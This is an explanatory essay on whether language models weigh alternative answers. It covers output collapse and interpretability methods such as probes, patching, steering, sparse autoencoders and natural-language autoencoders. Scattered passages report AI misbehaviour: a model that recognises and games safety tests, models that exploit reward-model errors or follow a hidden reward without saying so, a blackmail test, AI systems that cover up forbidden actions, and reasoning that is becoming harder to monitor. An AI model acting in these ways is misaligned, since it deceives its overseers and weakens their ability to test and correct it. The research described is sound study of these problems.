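Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models commit more sharply as they grow. The last column supports this, since the wrong token's probability stayed near 0.3 in base models of all sizes but rose with size in the tuned ones. But the other columns show that the large base models passed over an available answer about as often as the tuned versions did, so tuning mainly made the winning token more probable.

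The paper's other explanation, that correct answers lose because their probability is split between spellings, holds up less well in large models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable correct token averaged 0.26 in the strict failures and 0.78 in correct answers. The total for all correct tokens, given in an appendix, differed by about as much (about 0.26 against 0.79), so the correct answer mostly lost because its total probability was lower. Grouping the spellings before choosing an answer fixed only 2.4% of the strict failures in the tuned Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8% in the tuned Qwen2.5-72B.

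### Getting other answers back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. A collapsed model asked for one joke keeps returning the most probable one, but its most probable reply to a request for five is a list, which can include less common jokes.

In the Tulu-3 test, this prompt kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 23.8% for a direct request. Human raters also judged pairs of jokes to be more different with this prompt (3.01) than with a direct request (1.83), on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

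Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, and it is less clear that the probabilities help. A plain request for five jokes already scored 2.93, although for stories, adding probabilities raised the score from 2.76 to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared list prompts with and without probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, asking for all the answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding them raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

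Rewording a request for one answer also reduces repetition a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. Among answers that a second model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest wordings, but the effective number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

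Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several, including keeping rare but good answers in the preference data and rewarding novelty directly. The paper that attributes the problem to average reward proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would then have probabilities of 53% and 47%, instead of the 73% and 27% given by the earlier formula with *β* at 0.1.

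*OLLM* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2026) builds alternatives into a 1.7-billion-parameter model by adding two small modules that let it offer up to ten options for each next token. On a set of maths problems, ordinary fine-tuning reached about 51% correct and the new model reached about 70%. But the 70% assumes that something always selects the best option, so it measures the quality of the available options rather than the model's own ability to choose among them.

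The new prompt produced additional jokes without changing the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to produce them, even if a thousand direct requests would never have elicited them. Narrow output is therefore poor evidence that post-training erased the alternatives.

Asking for five jokes gives the model a different input from asking for one, and leads to a different computation, in which the model writes the second joke with the first already in the text. A model that lists five jokes may therefore not have represented all five when the user asked for one. Similarly, when the prompt excluded 42 and the model answered 37, 37 may have become a candidate only because of the exclusion.

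### What repeated answers cannot settle

Suppose a model asked to choose a restaurant answers "Sakura" in 990 of 1,000 samples. It may have compared the restaurants in every run. Or reward training may have left it with a stored preference for better-reviewed places, in which case the only comparison was the one raters made when they ranked answers. Either process could produce exactly the same output probabilities, so collecting more samples would not show which one the model used.

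The 10 "Bellini" answers are also weak evidence of whether the model weighs alternatives or settles on one, because the reward formula leaves some probability on any answer the reference model could give.

Changing the question is more informative than repeating it. If we make Sakura's reviews worse and the model switches to Bellini, we can rule out a fixed habit of naming Sakura, but the model may have just learned to associate bad reviews for one option with naming the other.

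## The methods for looking inside a model, and how much they recover

To tell whether a model compared options or used a learned association, researchers have to examine or alter its hidden states between the question and the answer. This field is called interpretability, and its methods can support three claims.

| Claim | In the dinner example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Something in the hidden states tracks how far away Bellini is | A method recovers the distance on questions it was not fitted to |
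| The model uses it | The distance affects which name the model gives | Changing that part of the hidden states changes the answer, and it also predicts the answer when nobody interferes |
| The description is complete | Nothing else in the hidden states bears on the choice | The described parts alone reproduce the model's answers, including on new questions |

To show that a model weighed the two restaurants, researchers must establish the first two claims for each one. Showing that the model never represented Bellini requires something close to the third claim, which no current method can establish.

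### Reading a middle layer as words

At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies its last hidden state by a table of all the token vectors, called the unembedding matrix *W<sub>U</sub>*, to get the logits. The logit lens does the same with the hidden state *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* from an earlier layer *ℓ*:

*logits<sub>ℓ</sub> = W<sub>U</sub> norm(h<sub>ℓ</sub>)*

Here *norm* is the rescaling that the model applies before this step. The result is a score for every token at every layer, so a researcher can follow how the scores for "Sakura" and "Bellini" rise and fall from layer to layer.

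This only works if a number in a given place means the same thing in every layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identify this assumption as the method's weakness. Suppose, leaving out the rescaling, that a middle layer has the hidden state (−0.3, 0.5). Sakura's token vector, (2.0, 1.0), gives a score of −0.1. Bellini's vector, (1.0, 0.5), with its constant of 0.1, gives 0.05, so Bellini seems ahead. But if the later layers swap the two numbers, Bellini's lead comes from reading them in the wrong order. The state that reaches the output is then (0.5, −0.3), which gives Sakura 0.7 and Bellini 0.45.

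The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, made of a matrix *A<sub>ℓ</sub>* and a vector *c<sub>ℓ</sub>*:

*logits<sub>ℓ</sub> = W<sub>U</sub> norm(A<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub> + c<sub>ℓ</sub>)*

Researchers fit *A<sub>ℓ</sub>* and *c<sub>ℓ</sub>* on a large body of text to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to those from the model's last layer. In the example, the fitted matrix would swap the two numbers, and the lens would put Sakura first.

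If a lens ranks "Sakura" first from layer 30 onwards, the coming answer is already predictable at layer 30. A reading of 50% for Sakura and 45% for Bellini at some layer may mean that the hidden state favours both restaurants, or that it doesn't yet contain anything that would separate them. When a tuned lens can't detect the decision in the hidden state, it also tends to split the probability between the two names, because that is the safest guess.

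A low score for Bellini also doesn't rule out that the model considered it. Both lenses are used to find words the model is about to write, and a model could represent a restaurant's merits without making its name more likely as the next word.

### Probes, and information that the model ignores

A probe looks for one particular piece of information. The researcher collects hidden states from many questions and labels each one, for instance by whether Bellini is far away. The most common probe is a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state into a probability that the label is "far":

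*p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))*

The fitting procedure picks the vector *w* and the constant *b* that make the correct labels most probable. The researcher then tests the probe on questions left out of the fitting.

A simpler probe needs no fitting beyond taking averages. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. If their average activity across many texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35), the line from zero to that point is a direction for "cat". The difference-of-means version subtracts a second average:

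*w = mean(h when far) − mean(h when near)*

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share, such as the topic of dinner. A new hidden state counts as "far" if its dot product with *w* is above a cutoff, usually halfway between the two groups.

Either probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. In the dinner example, the final hidden state could include a third number, *d*, for the walk to Bellini in hours, so that *h* = (1.0, 0.5, *d*). A probe with *w* = (0, 0, 1) would recover the walking time perfectly. But the token vectors, (2.0, 1.0, 0) for Sakura and (1.0, 0.5, 0) for Bellini, have a zero in the third place, so *d* doesn't affect the logits. They are 2.5 and 1.25 however long the walk is, and the model answers "Sakura". A researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy might wrongly report that the model had considered the walking time.

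A real model's hidden state may also carry information that matters only for a later word, or not at all. The maze agents that Luo and colleagues studied are a likely example, because a probe could often identify the best move while the agent made a worse one.

A probe can fail even when the hidden states contain the relevant information, because both kinds of probe divide hidden states with a flat boundary, and some patterns can't be separated that way. Suppose a model marked "Sakura is better" by giving two numbers in its hidden state the same sign and "Bellini is better" by giving them opposite signs. If each sign combination were equally common within its group, both groups would average zero, so the difference of means would also be zero. No choice of *w* and *b* would separate the groups, although the model's later layers might distinguish them easily.

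### Changing the hidden states

Patching runs a model on two versions of a question and copies a hidden state from one run into the other. Suppose version A praises Sakura's food and version B calls it disappointing. Let *D* be Sakura's logit minus Bellini's, and suppose it is 1.15 for version A and −0.85 for version B. The researcher runs version B, replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from version A, and lets the remaining layers finish. If *D* is now 0.65, the patch has restored three quarters of the difference:

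*(D<sub>patched</sub> − D<sub>B</sub>) / (D<sub>A</sub> − D<sub>B</sub>) = (0.65 + 0.85) / (1.15 + 0.85) = 0.75*

Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the reviews affect the answer.

A large effect shows that something in the copied state can change the choice, but not what that something is. The state might contain a value for Sakura or a finished decision to say "Sakura". One way to tell these apart would be to copy the same state into a third question, in which Bellini has superb reviews. A finished decision would still produce "Sakura", while a value for Sakura could lose to a higher value for Bellini.

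A patch with no effect proves little, because the same information may be present at other positions. Later layers can also compensate for a disturbance, which researchers call self-repair. In the position paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team list self-repair among the reasons interventions don't give clean information.

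Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of copying one:

*h′ = h + αv*

The vector *v* is often a difference of means, and *α* sets the strength. In the dinner example, if *v* is (−1, 0), adding *αv* to (1.0, 0.5) lowers Sakura's logit to 2.5 − 2*α* and Bellini's to 1.35 − *α*, so the answer changes to Bellini once *α* exceeds 1.15.

Almost any direction that favours one name will flip the answer if *α* is large enough. A careful experimenter therefore compares *v* with random vectors of the same length and checks that the text still makes sense. Even then, a signal that can shift choices is not always one the model ordinarily uses, as Ferraz and colleagues found.

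Some directions correspond to a clear concept but have little effect on behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

Steering can be useful without much understanding. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour and found none, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This is fairly good evidence that the recognition affected the model's choices, but it doesn't show whether the model compared good and bad behaviour in each test or followed a learned habit of acting well when tested.

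### Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

A probe can only find what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

*h ≈ ĥ = c + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …*

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a direction, and each *f<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly that direction is active. Training commonly minimises *‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣf<sub>i</sub>*, with all the *f<sub>i</sub>* at zero or above. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that most features end up at exactly zero. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

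If features for both "Bellini is close" and "Sakura has good reviews" were active before the model answered, that would be evidence that it represented both restaurants' merits. But the labels researchers give to features can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Teams that mapped the same model also reported different features.

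An attribution graph connects features across layers and to the output. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would change another, to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

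The graph contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model read the problem, and another for "ends in 92" that was active while it read the tool's result. The model's reply drew on both, but more strongly on the first. This is decent evidence that both answers were present and that their relative strength determined the output. Nothing in the graph shows that the model judged which source was more reliable, so the case meets the test for representation more clearly than the test for evaluation.

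Most graphs are not this clear. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come mostly from that quarter.

Part of the problem is that the features don't explain the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. Nanda and colleagues call this error significant and see no sign that it is going away. They also say they don't know how to interpret it, because nobody has worked out how small it must be before the features can support a given conclusion. When two options are nearly tied, even a small error could contain whatever decides between them.

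Dictionaries have also disappointed on practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues predicted that probes built from features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the probes mostly did not. Dictionaries did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Features were no better than the vector from one pair of prompts at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Nanda and colleagues still consider dictionaries a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as features that mark whether the model knows facts about a person or place.

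The absence of a feature from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They trained a dictionary on general text that didn't mention those errors. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Another method found that idea in the same model. Similarly, if a dictionary had no feature for Bellini's advantages, that would be weak evidence that the model had ignored them.

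### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one number of a final hidden state when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

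*J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub> over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t*

*lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>))*

The condition *t′ ≥ t* means the average covers effects on the current position and all later ones. If *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* left its input unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. In the earlier example, where later layers swap two numbers, *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* would be the matrix that swaps them. The tuned lens could arrive at the same matrix, but it would do so by fitting predictions, while the J-lens measures how the model responds to small changes. Averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to output a word from effects specific to one prompt.

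The J-lens outputs a ranked list of words, so it can show several at once. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote the numbers. The J-lens lists also contained "halfway" and "done", which track the count's progress, and "thoughts" and "consciousness", which fit the instruction to introspect. These words describe different aspects of one task and are not competing answers.

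If "Sakura" and "Bellini" both appeared near the top of such a list, the model would be ready to mention both, but this would also be true if it were about to explain a choice it had already made. To tell whether it was weighing them, a researcher would have to check whether the list also contained something about their merits, and whether changing that information changed the answer.

To intervene with the J-lens, a researcher measures how strongly the directions for two words are present in a hidden state, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed all the strongly active J-lens directions at once. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning within the forward pass. The lens therefore seems to find information that the model uses, at least for some tasks.

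The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that are a single token, so it would miss "Sakura" if the vocabulary splits that name in two. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they turn into predictions of the next word. Even in the layers between, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the lens can't capture most of the model's features. If "Bellini" were missing from every list, that would only show that the model wasn't close to putting Bellini into words.

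### Descriptions in ordinary language

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden state in whole sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives one hidden state and writes a description. The second, called the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

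*FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²*

*E* stands for the average over many hidden states, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average hidden state. The score would be 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance was missing from the descriptions.

This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on summaries of ordinary text. They later tested whether the wording carried hidden information by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered reconstruction accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the descriptions carries most of the information used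 for reconstruction.

NLA descriptions can mention several options, and one example comes close to addressing whether models weigh them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt promised a reward for even ones. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number, but with it the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the researchers, the NLA descriptions indicated that the model knew about the reward and was "weighing both odd and even responses without having committed to either".

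They then tested part of this account by editing the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into hidden states, and steered the model with the difference at a single token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit didn't specify which kind of number to give, this is good evidence that the model's choice depended on information about the reward.

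This is weaker evidence that the model weighs alternatives. The intervention confirmed that a hidden state carried the reward information, but nobody tested the claim that the model held both options open. The setup was also fragile. Small changes to the prompt and tiny numerical differences affected whether the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

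The verbalizer's training is another reason to distrust such descriptions. For the initial summaries, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. They recommended words such as "often" and "typically" wherever the model might be uncertain. A verbalizer may list several possible continuations because it learned that style from these summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and that a verbalizer could infer things that are not in the hidden state. Given a hidden state about two restaurants, it might well describe a comparison only because people in that situation usually make one.

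Invented content is common in these descriptions. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such claims against the original texts. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was too noisy to verify single claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. All these checks rely on knowing what was in the text, and nobody has a comparable record of what a model was weighing.

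The researchers therefore validated the descriptions indirectly. First, they edited descriptions and used the edited versions to steer the model. When they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of a hidden state from the middle of a poem, the model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. Second, they varied things that should affect the model's beliefs, such as how obviously a conversation was a test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of them mentioned being tested.

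This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and both were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 test sets, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised it, and steering away lowered it. The descriptions therefore contain information that the model doesn't write down. But the rates are only useful for comparisons, because flagging 20% of conversations doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

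In the same experiment, which tested whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model's own text expressed it. Its descriptions didn't mention suspicion even at tokens right next to a written statement of it. The descriptions also depend on the layer. With the model trained to exploit reward-model errors, descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from a layer two thirds of the way through did not. So if a description names only Sakura, Bellini may still be present in the same hidden state or in another layer.

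The computation required limits how thoroughly anyone can search. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries.

### Small models and large ones

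All these methods require access to hidden states, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models. Most experiments on choice therefore use open models, and usually small ones. Sion's Gemma-4-31B has about 31 billion parameters, while the largest current models have trillions. Results from small models don't show whether a larger model compares options that a small one can't represent together, or has learned so many answers that it needs fewer comparisons.

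The NLA and J-lens results on Claude are exceptions, but they come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outsiders can't repeat them on the same hidden states. Outsiders can at least test the methods on open models, since Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several of them and J-lens readouts are also available.

### What the laboratories think of their own methods

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues write that they were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models reason at length in writing and take many steps with external tools. Each sampled token and tool result feeds into the next computation,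 so even a full account of one forward pass would explain only a small part of what an agent does.

The team now picks concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and measures whether a method helps. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious work "one bet among several" and concede that it might succeed with more time and investment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, put Nanda's view more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

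Critics of this change doubt that working on useful tasks leads to understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that pragmatic work requires the extra work of looking inside a model and then has to compete with methods that don't, so research that improves understanding but loses that competition would disappear. It cites NLAs as a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of a hidden state produced a description, and the description may be invented.

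The critics have a point when the question is whether a model weighs alternatives. A steering vector can correct a behaviour without showing whether the model compared any options, so success on practical tasks may not answer the question. It is especially hard to show that a model settled on one option without representing others, because that requires knowing that nothing was missed, and only the ambitious programme aims to be that complete.

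In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata found that it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointed shapes.

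In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who in 2023 could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, the researcher now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%, though this counts the two "poles" of a neuron separately. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

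Hindustan Times also reports Nanda's objection that a neuron's main meaning is not its complete meaning. A neuron for pointed objects could play a very different role when another neuron is also active. A comparison between two restaurants would presumably depend on such combinations, so a dictionary of single neurons could be accurate and still not contain it.

Anthropic had long pursued interpretability's most ambitious goal of breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes how models think at different levels of detail. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer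 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Another reason is that the written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve a problem without writing down the steps may also be able to compare two restaurants without writing down the comparison. So a chain of thought that mentions only Sakura is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model never considered Bellini.

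## How one option wins inside a single pass

A multiple-choice question is the simplest way to study a choice without written reasoning, because the model can answer with a single token. The dinner question could end with "(A) Bellini, five minutes away", then "(B) Sakura, better reviews, half an hour away", then "Answer: (". To continue correctly, the model has to choose a restaurant and find its letter.

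A model can succeed at the first step and fail at the second. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) reports that some models favour the answer "A" and others "D", and that the attention states inside small models often indicate a better answer than the letter the model outputs.

### Judging the options while reading them

In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at the end of Bellini's line can therefore reflect the question and Bellini, but nothing about Sakura, which comes later. By the end of Sakura's line, the hidden state can reflect both restaurants.

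*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) shows that this affects answers. It compares prompts that put a background passage before the options with prompts that put it after them. When the passage comes after, the hidden states at the options can't contain anything from it. Replacing those states with the ones from passage-first prompts raised performance by 6.0 points, so the models evidently use some of what they compute about the options while reading them.

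*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) looks for a judgment of each option in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It uses 2,365 school science questions with four options, and 100 artificial colour questions that contain their own answer, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The first probe takes the hidden state at the line break after an option and predicts whether that option is the answer. It does well on unseen science questions from the middle layers onwards. Without retraining, it also ranks the right option first on every colour question in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. The probe therefore seems to detect a general signal that an option fits the question, and not just facts about science.

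A second probe used hidden states from after the last option to predict which of the four options would win. It became accurate in the middle layers at the line break following the last option, but only in late layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

In ordinary prompts the first option is always A and the second is B, so this probe could have been decoding either position or letter. To separate them, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the texts in place, as if the dinner question listed "(B) Bellini" first and "(A) Sakura" second. If Sakura wins, its position is "second" but its letter is "A". Just after the last option, the probe could still decode the winner's position but no longer its letter. Near the end of the prompt, it could decode the letter almost perfectly but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to represent the winner as "the second option" at first,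 and to connect it with "A" only when they are about to answer.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes a similar delay. When prompts labelled the options with unusual letters such as C and D, a fine-tuned Olmo 7B model began to favour the correct label only in later layers. There was some evidence that the model first predicted "A" or "B" and then switched to the letters in the prompt.

### Which of these signals control the answer

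Wong and colleagues tested the marks with a narrow form of patching. They paired each prompt with a version in which the correct option and a wrong one had swapped either letters or texts, so that the right answer changed, for example, from A to B. While the model processed the changed version, they replaced one number at the line breaks with its value from the original prompt. That number was the amount of the probe's direction in the hidden state. They then measured how much of the logit for "A" this restored, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all. The table also shows the results of copying the whole hidden state.

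| Which option received which value | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by letter, mark only | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Matched by text, mark only | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Matched by letter, whole state | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Matched by text, whole state | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

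Wong and colleagues infer from the first two rows that the mark is coupled to the letter, but there is a simpler explanation. Because the correct text is the same in both versions, matching by text gives it a high mark it already had, so we shouldn't expect the answer to change. Matching by letter gives the high mark to a wrong option, and the model becomes more likely to choose that option's letter. Under either explanation, the marks affect the answer, strongly in Llama and moderately in Qwen.

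In the last row, where the letters were swapped, copying the whole state at the line break from "(A) white" to "(B) white" pushed the models towards "A". That state therefore seems to include the option's letter as well as the mark, in a place where a later position can use it.

By contrast, changing the winner signal just after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, although the probe could detect the winner there. The same edit at the final "(" more than restored the full logit. Wong and colleagues write that models "commit to a winning option before they are prompted to respond", but the patching doesn't support that. The early winner signal may be a by-product, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The last position could also collect the marks directly from the separate options, without using a decision made earlier.

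### How attention could compare options

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes how such marks could lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to output a letter. In one example, the prompt asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865. Features that the researchers interpret as "correct answer" were active on the 1945 option, and a small group of attention heads used them. (An attention head is one of several operations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own pattern of drawing on earlier positions.) These heads tended to draw on positions with "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers weakened the features on 1945 and added them to one of the wrong years, the model's answer changed.

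This could be a form of weighing because of how attention is computed. A head gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into shares with a softmax, the formula that also turns logits into probabilities. In an invented example that ignores the rest of the prompt, a head gives Bellini's line a score of 1 and Sakura's line a score of 3. Sakura's share is then *e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*¹), or 88%, so the head mostly copies Sakura's letter to the last position. If Bellini's score rises to 4 and Sakura's stays at 3, Sakura's share drops to 27%. What the head copies therefore depends on both scores, even though no separate step compares the restaurants. If those scores follow the restaurants' merits, the model is weighing the restaurants.

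Kamath and colleagues did not fully demonstrate this last step. Their method explains why one position gets a high score, but they say they can't yet automatically pick out the important effects that lower the other positions' scores.

### Why a mark on each option is not enough

Suppose a prompt asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, then lists (A) rock and (B) paper. At the end of option A, the model has no basis for marking it correct or incorrect, because rock beats scissors but loses to paper, and the model hasn't reached option B. The same problem arises when a decisive detail, or the question itself, comes after the options.

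Models can often answer correctly even when the options come before the question. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 91.8% of easy science questions right in this format, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. When the options come first, the hidden states at the options can't mark which one answers the question, so the model must match them to the question later. The attention heads that contributed most directly to the right letter were nearly the same in both formats, as they were in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models on simpler word tasks. If the models relied mainly on such marks when the question came first, we would expect them to use different heads in the two formats.

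The comparison doesn't fully support that inference, because it covered only heads that directly affect the output. The same heads could copy the winning letter to the end in both formats even if the earlier computations were quite different. The drop of about 7 points is also consistent with marks helping when the question comes first. Together with the patching results, this suggests that the models can use marks to reach an answer but also have at least one other way to reach it.

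A mark on a later option can also reflect a comparison with earlier ones. For example, the hidden state at the end of "paper" could encode that paper beats rock. Wong and colleagues saw a hint of this, since the hidden states at an option's letter differed depending on whether the previous option had been correct. In the dinner question, the hidden states on Sakura's line could encode that Sakura is better than Bellini, but those on Bellini's line could not encode this comparison because Sakura comes later.

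The dinner question is more like rock-paper-scissors than the questions in most of these experiments are, because Bellini is the right choice only if Sakura isn't better. "White" is the right colour whatever the other options are, so a model can recognise it without comparing anything. The evidence for marks comes mostly from questions like the colour one, where recognising one option would be enough.

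### Looking for the layer that fixes the answer

The experiments so far compared positions in the prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, stayed at the last position and followed the answer through the layers. They applied the logit lens to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets, and ranked the letters A to D at every layer. They then averaged the rank of the letter that the model finally chose. With *r<sub>ℓ</sub>* for that average at layer *ℓ*, the hard decision layer is the one with the biggest improvement:

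*hard decision layer = the ℓ that maximises r<sub>ℓ−1</sub> − r<sub>ℓ</sub>*

An average rank of 2.5 is what random ordering would give, and 1 means that the eventual answer is always ahead. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank just before it | Average rank at it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
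|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
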